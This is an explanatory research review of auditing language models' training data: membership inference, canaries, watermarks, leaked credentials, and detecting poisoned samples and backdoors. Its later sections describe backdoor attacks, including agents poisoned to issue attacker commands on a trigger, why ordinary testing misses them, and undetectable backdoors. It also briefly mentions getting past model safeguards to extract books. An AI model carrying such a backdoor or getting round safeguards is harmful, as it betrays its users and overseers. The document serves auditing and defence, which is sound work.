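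Zhang and colleagues consider planted canaries and the extraction of long passages sounder proof. Other researchers have tried to make ordinary membership tests more reliable.

### Testing many items together

A single document provides only weak evidence, so one approach, called dataset inference, tests whether a developer used a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. It compares the collection's scores with those of similar documents that were never available for training. Random noise in the scores averages out over many documents.

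The gain can be large. In the OLMo experiment, the auditor needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. That rose to 87 pairs when the reference was a published version of the model from before the second training stage, which is closer to what an outsider might have.

However, averaging does not remove a systematic difference between the two groups. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 scientific papers with StackExchange posts, none of which they had inserted into the training data. The test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. The model had trained on other scientific papers, so it had got better at predicting papers in general. The Harry Potter objection also applies to collections, since a well-known archive influences what other people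 write.

Niu and colleagues offer a more complete statistical framework, which can test a single document, test a collection, or list the suspicious documents within it. They split each document into passages and score every passage, then combine the scores in a way that lets a few revealing passages stand out. Next they compare the document's score with those of *n* known non-members. If *k* of these score at least as high, the document's p-value is

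$$p = \frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

A small p-value means that few documents absent from the training data look as suspicious as the one being tested. With 99 documents known to be absent, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, so an auditor who wants a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999.

The team tested the framework on scientific papers with Pythia-6.9B, a model whose training data is public. The framework identified 15.6 per cent of members, the papers that were in the training data, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. In collections where half the papers were members, the collection test succeeded about 75 per cent of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. But when the team limited wrong entries in a list of members to an average of 10 per cent, the list included fewer than a tenth of the actual members. An auditor could therefore be confident that a developer had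 trained on part of a collection without being able to identify most of the documents used.

Fine-tuning data was easier to detect. After a model was fine-tuned for two passes over about 90,000 medical questions and answers, the framework identified 53 per cent of the items in that data, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. This is encouraging for auditors concerned about material added late in training, though they also need access to the model from before fine-tuning.

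The framework's error limits hold only if the known non-members are comparable with the absent documents under test. Niu and colleagues prove that if the two groups differ by an amount *δ*, the error limit rises by at most *δ*. But an outsider has no reliable way to measure *δ* for a closed model, and so must assume the groups are comparable without being able to confirm it. In the medical experiment, filling the comparison group with long answers pushed the share of wrong identifications above the 10 per cent limit when few of the tested records were members.

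### Audits without retraining, and tests that use the weights

Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, try to correct for differences between items the auditor knows were in the training data (members), such as old Wikipedia pages, and items the auditor knows were not (non-members). A separate classifier estimates how likely each item is to be a member from its content alone, and the auditor discounts the part of the test's success that these estimates can explain. Without this correction, if members are books from before 2020 and non-members are books from after 2023, even a program that gives every book the same response could appear to leak information.

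The team tried this method on an image classifier and a small language model, and it produced usable estimates when the two groups overlapped enough. It estimates how much the model reveals about its training items in general. It cannot determine whether one disputed document was in the corpus, because it starts with items that the auditor already knows were or were not in the training data. The estimate is also a lower limit, so a low figure doesn't show that the model reveals little.

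An auditor who has the model's weights can look for a stronger signal than the loss in an item's gradient, the list of small changes to the weights that would make the model fit that item better. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, found that training items tend to produce stable gradients that resemble one another, while other items produce noisier ones. Their method, GradAudit, uses items known to be in or out of the training data to learn which parts of the gradient are informative, then measures how closely a new item's gradient resembles those of the known training items.

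Researchers evaluated one membership test on models that take both pictures and text. Across seven experiments, its AUC ranged from 63.7 to 92.7 per cent. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the test identified between 13.5 and 66.8 per cent of the items that were in the training data.

The highest AUC came from a model fine-tuned on 1,000 captioned fashion pictures, where the plain loss test already reached 90.9 per cent. In two other experiments, the members came from one medical dataset and the non-members from another, so some of the apparent success may reflect differences between the datasets. The most convincing result is for BLIP-ITM, a model that matches pictures with captions. Members and non-members came from the same dataset, and GradAudit reached 87.2 per cent while no other method passed 60 per cent.

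An auditor with access to a model's weights can compute a better score, but still does not know how often a model trained without the item would have produced the same score, so Zhang and colleagues' argument still applies. Access to weights does help in investigations where a regulator can demand both the weights and a sample of confirmed training items.

### How a developer can dispute a positive result

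If the test gives a strong positive result, the developer can reply that it trained on something similar. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that standard tests do not reliably distinguish an exact record from similar texts. A high score for a news article may come from a copy on another site, a lightly edited version or a long quotation. The distinction matters if the claim is about a password, since changing one character makes it a different password. It matters much less for an abuse image, because a resized copy is just as illegal as the original.

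A developer can also weaken the test before training by rewording the data. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) imagine a dispute between a prosecutor who has a suspect text and can query the model, and a developer who may have reworded its training data, before a judge who cannot see that data. They fine-tuned models on original and on reworded texts, then tested for the originals. With LoRA fine-tuning, rewording lowered the AUC of the strongest test, which used a reference model, from 0.84–0.92 to 0.67–0.75. The models trained on reworded text did no worse at answering questions about the material, so the developer would have kept the benefit of using it.

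Even with rewording, some tests still reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after full fine-tuning, in which all the weights change. But the scores shifted enough to make any threshold chosen in advance unreliable, and Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference is not sufficient evidence on its own. They also note that in Bartz v. Anthropic the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

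Kong and colleagues showed in 2023 that a developer can often plausibly rebut a claim that it trained on a particular item, even without having changed its data. The developer produces a record of a training run that never used the item but leads to practically the same model. The real run may have been different, so the record does not prove the developer innocent, but an outsider who has only the model cannot tell which account is true because the model's weights fit both.

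### What a single positive result is worth

Even if everyone accepted a test's error rates, the value of a positive result would depend on how common members are among the items tested. Suppose a test catches 10 per cent of members with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. This is better than Banaei and colleagues managed at that rate for documents that appeared once, where even their improved score caught only 2.9 per cent. An auditor applies the test to a million candidates, of which one in 1,000 was really in the corpus:

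| | Number of items | Test reports "present" |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 1,000 | 100 |
| Not in the corpus | 999,000 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,099 |

Only 100 of the 1,099 positive results are correct, or about 9 per cent. More generally, if *π* is the share of candidates that were in the corpus,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

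where TPR is the true positive rate. For nine in ten positive results to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 90,000, assuming that the test still caught 10 per cent of members. By the p-value formula above, an auditor would need roughly 90,000 comparable non-members to set such a threshold.

The same test is much more persuasive when the auditor already has good reason to suspect the item. A positive result multiplies the odds that the item was present by 100, the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. If server logs and other evidence had already put the probability at 50 per cent, a positive result would raise it to about 99 per cent. Membership inference is therefore better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to searching a large collection of files.

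A negative result provides very little evidence in either situation. The test misses 90 per cent of the items that were in the training data, so an item with a 50 per cent probability of having been included still has a probability of about 47 per cent after a negative result.

### Which contaminants an auditor can test for

All these tests measure the model's response to the item, so the tester must have the item. This rules out most auditors for CSAM, because they cannot legally possess the images. They cannot use a list of hashes instead, because an image cannot be reconstructed from its hash.

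To set a threshold, an organisation that is permitted to hold the images would also need comparable abuse images that were certainly absent from the corpus. Pictures that police seized before anyone shared them online might qualify, but they could differ in age or quality from the ones that circulated, which would bring back the problem of unequal groups.

The method depends on the kind of image model. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise added to pictures. A tester can add noise to the suspect picture and measure how accurately the model removes it. An unusually small error suggests that the picture was in the training data, as a low loss does for text, and LiRA can compare the error across reference models in the same way. The tester usually needs the model's weights, because a commercial image service returns a finished picture without an error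 score.

For models that learn from pictures and captions together, the test result may also depend on the caption. Zhu and colleagues shuffled the captions among training pictures, so the model had seen every picture and caption but not in those combinations. GradAudit distinguished the original pairs from the shuffled ones with an AUC of 85.5 per cent, but could barely tell the shuffled pairs from new material. This is useful for proving that a model learned a particular pair, but an auditor who has an abuse image from the training data with the wrong caption might get a negative result. A collection of known images may not include the text that accompanied each copy online.

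When poisoned samples are unknown, only the attacker has the text to test. Investigators could run the test if they recovered some of the planted documents, perhaps from the attacker's own website. An attack that needs around 250 documents would give them a collection to test, which is much easier than testing a single document. They would still need similar documents that the model had not trained on for comparison. If they wrote some in the same style, the model might predict those well too, because it had learned the attacker's pattern from the originals, and the test would be less powerful. A positive result would be evidence only that the documents were in the training data.

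Leaked secrets suit the method best. The owner has the exact string and may lawfully use it. If a computer generated an access key at random, the owner can rank it against other keys that the same program was equally likely to issue. Documents and pictures usually lack such a fair comparison. The ranking can still be wrong if the key's format or the text around it favours the real key, so the owner should keep both the same for every alternative. Even a fair test can miss a key, because it is short and may have appeared only once.

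## Checking for leaked secrets with extraction and planted markers

Working passwords and access keys are common in the web data that developers collect. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports a scan of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which holds about 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages. Leon's employer, Truffle Security, makes the scanning software, which searches files for strings that look like credentials and tries each one on the service that issued it. The scan found 11,908 that still worked. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one in 1,000, because many sites carried the same key, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

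Truffle Security's scan does not fully support the title of Leon's post. The company searched the raw archive, not DeepSeek's training corpus, and developers discard most of a crawl. The Olmo 3 team, for example, kept less than 4 per cent of the Common Crawl documents it started with. Many of the keys were also in the code behind a page, such as the HTML of a sign-up form, which developers discard if they extract only the readable text.

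Some secrets do get into training data. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey describes a later scan by the same company of the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The scan found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets, including some in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. Because some datasets contain data copied from others, 44 per cent of the credentials were in more than one.

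Secrets can also leak through chat logs. Ayrey traced one key from a single ChatGPT conversation, through a public collection of chats, into 1,131 datasets. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found real secrets in 111 of 209 coding conversations that software had flagged. In 84 of those 111, the user had supplied the secrets.

How much filtering helps depends on what the filter detects. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) compared two releases of Dolma, an earlier Allen Institute dataset. The newer release took its code from a collection already filtered to remove secrets and email addresses, and 65 per cent fewer of its code snippets contained secret keys. Snippets with phone numbers, which the filter apparently did not cover, rose by 16 per cent.

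Secrets without a distinctive format are harder to filter. The code-hosting site GitHub has blocked uploads containing recognised secrets by default since February 2024. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports 543,699 working credentials in The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public code repositories assembled for training language models. Of these credentials, 51.8 per cent were of types that GitHub's default block lets through, such as database logins. A developer who filtered training data with the same patterns would miss them too.

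### Why reproducing a key is strong evidence

Suppose an access key consists of 32 random hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), which allows 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. If an auditor collects *N* strings from a model and compares them with *M* real keys that it never trained on, the probability of a coincidental match is at most

$$\frac{N \times M}{16^{32}}$$

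With a million strings and a million keys, that is about 3 in 10²⁷. The randomness comes from the program that issued the keys, so the calculation holds no matter how the model behaves.

Only the random characters in a key count as evidence, because many providers start every key with the same few letters, which a model can learn from any example. Partial matches are also much weaker evidence than they look. If the auditor accepts a match on the first eight random characters, there are only 4.3 billion possibilities, and the same million strings and million keys would produce about 230 matches by chance.

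Zhang and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. If all plausible outputs are about equally likely, the chance that a model produces a text it never trained on is roughly the number of prompts the auditor tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. An auditor can calculate this for keys, because the number of possible keys is known exactly and a good key generator makes them equally likely, but not for news articles, because nobody can count the plausible ways to continue one.

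For ordinary prose, the auditor has to measure how often a model's output matches a text by coincidence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave an open model, OLMo 2 32B, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written after that data ended. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent successes could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the second figure came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

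A model might guess a password that a person chose, such as a season followed by a year, because such passwords are more predictable than random keys. If a model outputs a random key, this proves that some copy of the key was in the corpus, but not that the model trained on the owner's own files. The developer may have collected the key from a stranger's copy of the code or from a chat log.

### What researchers have extracted from commercial models

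In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extracted six access keys from deployed models: three from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. They found a public match on GitHub for each key, which makes it very unlikely that the models invented them. But the team did not try the keys, for ethical reasons, so some could be expired or dummy examples that programmers copy from one another. Six examples are also too few to give a good estimate of how often models leak keys.

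The largest extractions from commercial models have been of books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered the following shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, almost word for word:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
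| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The team had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 but not in the other two. It also tried other books, and most of its experiments recovered 10 per cent or less. A famous novel is an easy case because the web has many copies and quotations of it, while a leaked key may appear on only one page.

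### Why a failed attempt proves little

The best evidence on failed extraction attempts comes from models with public training data, because the tester knows that the secret was present. Rabin and colleagues took code containing email addresses, phone numbers or secret keys from the training data of OLMo 7B, hid the sensitive part and asked the model to supply it. The newer version of the model gave the right answer for at most 0.63 per cent of prompts in one attempt and 2.41 per cent within ten attempts. It revealed no secret keys on ordinary programming tasks.

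This test missed about 98 per cent of the items it should have found, even though the testers knew the surrounding text. If an owner thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a key was in the corpus, failing to find it with a test this weak would lower that estimate only to about 49 per cent. The model is small and the successes were few, so the miss rate for a current commercial model could be quite different.

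Filtering a corpus does not guarantee a lower extraction rate either. The newer OLMo was trained on far fewer secret keys than the older one, but the most effective kind of prompt extracted keys from it more often. Rabin and colleagues treat this as something to investigate further, since it rests on a few dozen successes in thousands of attempts.

Models can also fail to reproduce famous material. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) tested models on code from some of the best-known open-source projects, which the models' developers had probably collected. No model reproduced a single function or any of the notes that programmers attach to their changes.

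Such failures have several possible causes. Deduplication may have left only one copy of the secret, and safety training or an output filter may block anything that resembles a key. The auditor's prompt may also be too different from the text that surrounded the secret in the corpus.

Someone who sees only a model's finished text may miss even strong memorisation. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author, which was not. Passages covering 68.5 per cent of the older novel had a higher probability than any original passage in the newer one. But only 12.3 per cent of the older novel would be likely to be generated word for word within 100,000 attempts. An auditor with access to token probabilities can therefore find much memorised text that an ordinary customer would miss.

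### Planting a canary and ranking it

A random access key works as evidence because its owner knows how many other keys were equally possible. Owners of other kinds of data can get the same evidence by planting a random string, called a canary, in their website or dataset before anyone collects the data.

The owner defines a set *X* of possible strings, picks one at random, and includes only that one in the published data. When the model comes out, the owner measures its loss on every string in *X*, with identical surrounding text, and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest. If the published string, called the canary, ranks near the top, this suggests that the model trained on it.

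Zhang and colleagues prove how unlikely this is to happen by chance. Take any model whose training had no connection with the choice of canary. Its ranking of *X* would be the same whichever string the computer had picked. At most *k* strings can occupy the first *k* places, and the computer was equally likely to pick any string in the set, so

$$\Pr[\text{rank}(x) \le k] \le \frac{k}{|X|}$$

where *x* is the canary and |*X*| is the number of strings in the set. This is true of every such model, so it remains true after averaging over all the ways that training could have gone. The owner can therefore state a false positive rate without retraining the model or seeing the corpus.

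In Zhang and colleagues' example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number, one of a billion possibilities, to each article. If the model never trained on an article's number, the chance that that number ranks first among the billion is at most one in a billion, and the chance that it ranks in the top 1,000 is at most one in a million.

Scoring a billion strings would be slow, but a random sample is enough. If the canary ranks ahead of 999,999 randomly chosen alternatives, the chance of this happening by coincidence is one in a million. An owner who repeats the test on 50 models has 50 chances of a false alarm and should multiply the probability by 50.

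The guarantee depends on how the string was drawn, so the owner needs a record of the draw that a sceptic would accept. Otherwise a dishonest owner could test the model first and then claim to have drawn whichever string it rated most likely. Depositing the set of candidate strings and the chosen string with a notary before publication would prevent this. The string must also mean nothing to readers, because if people quote it, the model can learn it from them.

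### Exposure and how often to repeat a marker

The ranking method comes from *The Secret Sharer*, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 to measure how much language models memorise by accident. They expressed the result as a canary's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |X| - \log_2 \text{rank}(x)$$

For a nine-digit number, exposure is about 29.9 if the canary ranks first and 19.9 if it ranks 1,000th. Each additional point halves the probability that the canary ranked that high by chance, so an exposure of 19.9 corresponds to the same one-in-a-million probability as before.

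The rank test limits false alarms, but it can miss a canary that was in the corpus. It detects a canary only if the model has memorised the string, which usually takes repetition. In 2024 Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tested copyright traps, made-up sequences that an author hides in a book, on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect medium-length traps even after 100 repetitions, but they detected 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times with an AUC of about 0.75.

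The number of repetitions needed varies. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, eight copies of a whole scientific paper were usually enough, although the testers had an almost ideal reference model. A large commercial model might also memorise a trap after fewer repetitions than a small one.

Repeating a marker a thousand times makes the developer more likely to remove it, because deduplication removes identical sequences. A publisher can instead plant many different markers once each and combine the results. Suppose it plants 100, each drawn independently from its own set. If the model trained on none of them, about 10 should rank in the top tenth of their sets. The chance that 30 or more would is about one in 40 million, so that result would be convincing even though no single marker's rank would be.

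### Watermarks

A watermark spreads the marker through the wording of a text. The publisher uses a language model to write or reword the text, and a secret random seed divides that model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list. The model favours green words, but too slightly for readers to notice. A new model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference, and the publisher can look for it by counting green words in the new model's output.

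Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the publisher collects 10,000 words of output. Without influence from the watermark, about 5,000 should be green, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 would be four standard deviations above that, which happens by chance about once in 30,000 tests. This calculation treats each word as a separate draw, so the publisher should count a repeated phrase only once. The publisher needs only the model's output text for this test, whereas ranking a canary requires token probabilities.

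According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers can detect a watermark with high confidence when it covers as little as 5 per cent of the training text. That is little text in a fine-tuning dataset, but a web-scale corpus is far larger. In the Olmo team's main training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, it would be 295 billion tokens, more than any newspaper has published. Watermarks therefore look much more useful for checking whether a developer fine-tuned a model on a particular company's data than whether it pretrained the model on that data.

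### What a planted marker can reveal about harmful content

Markers cannot help with data that a developer has already collected. They also test whether a model trained on a particular source, while an auditor looking for contaminants usually wants to know whether it trained on particular items. A canary on a photo-sharing site might show that a developer used the site's pages, but not that the corpus includes an abuse image from another page there. Poisoned samples are also hard to detect this way, because the auditor would have to guess in advance which sites an attacker would use.

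Filtering also makes negative results harder to interpret. A natural place for a canary is the hidden code of a web page, where readers won't see and quote it. But a developer who extracts only visible text will remove the canary and keep the article. A random string in the visible text may survive that step, but a quality filter may then discard it as gibberish.

To check for leaked secrets, an auditor could plant two kinds of canary in the same code files, one that looks like an access key and one that looks like an ordinary serial number, both with the same number of random characters. If the serial numbers rank high and the fake keys do not, the developer probably used the files but removed the secrets. The auditor would first need to check on an open model that both kinds are equally easy to memorise.

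### What a company should do about its own leaked key

A company that finds its key on a public page should deal with the key before investigating any model:

1. Revoke the key and issue a new one. Once the key stops working, every copy is harmless, including copies in datasets that the company will never find.
2. Check the access logs for use by strangers, going back to the date of the leak.
3. Search public code and open training datasets for the revoked key. A match there is direct evidence and costs less than testing a closed model. It also shows which text surrounded the key.
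4. Test the model with the revoked key. If the service provides token probabilities, rank the key against a large number of random keys in the same format, with the same text around each. If it provides only finished text, check whether the model completes the key from that surrounding text.
5. Report a positive result to the developer, and ask it to block the string in the model's output and remove it from future training data.

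Companies often neglect the first step. In Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 88 per cent of 10,616 leaked keys for Amazon's cloud service still worked when researchers retested them in August 2026. The working keys had a median age of five years.

A company cannot count on someone else to revoke a leaked key. GitHub forwards many leaked keys to the services that issued them but, as Truffle Security points out, does not require those services to revoke them. Amazon alerts customers and can restrict an exposed key but leaves the customer to replace it, according to the trade site Techzine.

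Testing a key while it still works could put it into the next training corpus. Ranking a key means sending it to the developer's service, and many developers train on what users type.

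## Looking for poisoned samples through the model's behaviour

An auditor looking for poisoned samples has no exact string to test for, unlike the owner of a leaked key. The auditor has no list of poisoned documents, and the trigger for a backdoor could be almost any word, phrase or topic.

Reading the documents might not help either. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoned documents written as ordinary prose usually worked better than ones that openly acted out the bad behaviour. Conventional security software is no use for finding backdoors, because they are part of the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts them with malware hidden in a model's files, which existing scanners can find.

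### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that at least one kind of backdoor takes a roughly constant number of poisoned samples, rather than a fixed share of the training data as researchers used to assume. In a large corpus, even a share of 0.1 per cent is an enormous amount of text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were smaller models that trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

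The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so a model with a working backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. The number of poisoned samples also mattered much more than their share of the data in smaller experiments with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German and with poisoned fine-tuning data.

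But writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic fine-tuning. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour in 2026. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker in response to a trigger. When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts if the trigger was ordinary text that users might type themselves, and on 10.5 per cent if it was a rare string.

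So backdoors can survive clean fine-tuning, but this one took roughly half a million poisoned documents, a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, which is far more than 250. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated adding text to other people's web pages and estimated that about 0.13 per cent of attempts would survive crawling and filtering. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the final corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. Their poisoned text made models favour one company over a rival, without any trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with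 709 million kept less than 15 per cent.

Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with larger models more vulnerable after fine-tuning. The two teams planted different behaviours, and all their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so it is unclear which trend would hold for a commercial model.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

An auditor with no special access can send a model many prompts and look for strange replies, but this would not have exposed the poisoned agents. They never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples on copies of the test prompts with the trigger removed. Testing their general ability would not have helped either. After the first stage of training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned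 model.

Random prompts are hopeless against a fixed trigger. Suppose the trigger is five tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The number of possible five-token sequences is

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

If the auditor sends a billion prompts of 1,000 random tokens each, the prompts contain about 10¹² five-token sequences. The chance that at least one of them is the trigger is about 1 in 34 billion.

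Real users' prompts are a better choice if the trigger is something people naturally write. If it appears in one prompt in a million, a sample of about 3 million has a 95 per cent chance of including it. But the auditor still has to notice the result, and a weak backdoor often has no effect even when the trigger is present. With the 2,500-document model above, even an auditor who knew the trigger would need about 210 different prompts, with 32 attempts at each, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the command at least once.

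An auditor is much more likely to find a trigger if the model also reacts to inexact versions of it. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried parts of a five-token trigger on models they had poisoned. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An auditor could find a backdoor like that by trying every token in the vocabulary. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response.

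Auditors cannot rely on backdoors reacting to inexact versions of their triggers. Another of Microsoft's model families reacted much less to partial triggers, and the language-switching and fine-tuning backdoors in the 250-document study mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. An attacker could also train a model to react only to the exact phrase.

### Searching for the trigger or its effect

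Some methods improve on random prompting. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, because poisoned models tend to pick up such patterns more easily than clean ones. It needs only the model's replies. BAIT uses token probabilities to reconstruct the output the attacker wanted, then has another language model judge whether that output looks suspicious.

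Microsoft's team compared both methods with its own scanner, which needs access to the model's weights. The table shows the share of poisoned models that each method detected.

| Model family | Poisoned models | ICLScan (replies) | BAIT (token probabilities) | Microsoft's scanner (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 67% | did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 0% | 43% | 67% |
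| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 33% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 42% | 77% | 83% |

The ICLScan figures overstate how well it would work in an audit, because it detected these backdoors only when the researchers supplied the exact output that the backdoor made the model write. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would not have that information. BAIT works only on backdoors with a fixed output. Both methods did worse here than in their inventors' own tests, although a competitor made these measurements.

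### Scanning the weights and activations

Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised some of the poisoned examples. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue freely under 510 different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce whole training examples, including the trigger.
2. Find strings that recur across these outputs, and cut them into short candidate triggers.
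3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measure three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the candidate while it processes the question, its next-token choices become unusually certain, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the output enough.

The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor made them repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, even a scanner with a false positive rate of 21 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none.

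A real backdoor might be harder to find than these test ones. The researchers made 45 of the 47 models by fine-tuning them on data with many poisoned examples, which encourages memorisation. A few hundred poisoned documents in a web-scale corpus might leave much less to extract. The triggers were also fixed strings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that real ones may depend on context. The last step requires a measure of what counts as a suspicious change. The team had measures for repetitive output and insecure code, so detecting a backdoor that quietly recommended a certain product would require another.

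Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own. Their method compares activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes a prompt. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, which the ordinary prompts do not trigger. The auditor then runs other prompts through both models and reads those on which the activations differ most.

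This method produces a ranked list of prompts to investigate, so it has no detection rate or false positive rate. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored each list from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The list for a model that reacted to obsessive talk about Harry Potter scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. Scores varied widely among models that reacted to fixed strings. One scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order, while two others scored 0.85 and 0.80, both against 0.31.

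The method can give clues to a trigger that the auditor has never seen, because prompts on related subjects also stand out. The test conditions made detection easier, though. About 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples for the team's own backdoors contained the trigger, a far higher share than in the 250-document study. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

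Other work on models' internals has had mixed results. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts containing a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to work out unknown triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement about the date. The attempt succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

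### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Better scanners will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can secretly make the classifier approve anyone who makes a tiny change to their application, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

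A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no test that runs in a feasible amount of time can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. For every such test *A*,

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

where *h* is an honestly trained model, *h̃* is a backdoored one, and *A* = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor. The term negl(*λ*) is a number that becomes vanishingly small as the security setting *λ*, roughly the length of the secret key, increases. Any feasible test therefore raises the alarm almost as often on honest models as on backdoored ones.

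The proof for auditors who can only query the model assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a check to the model so that its answer changes only when the input contains a valid signature. An auditor without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. This method works for any classifier, but someone who can inspect the model's workings might spot the check.

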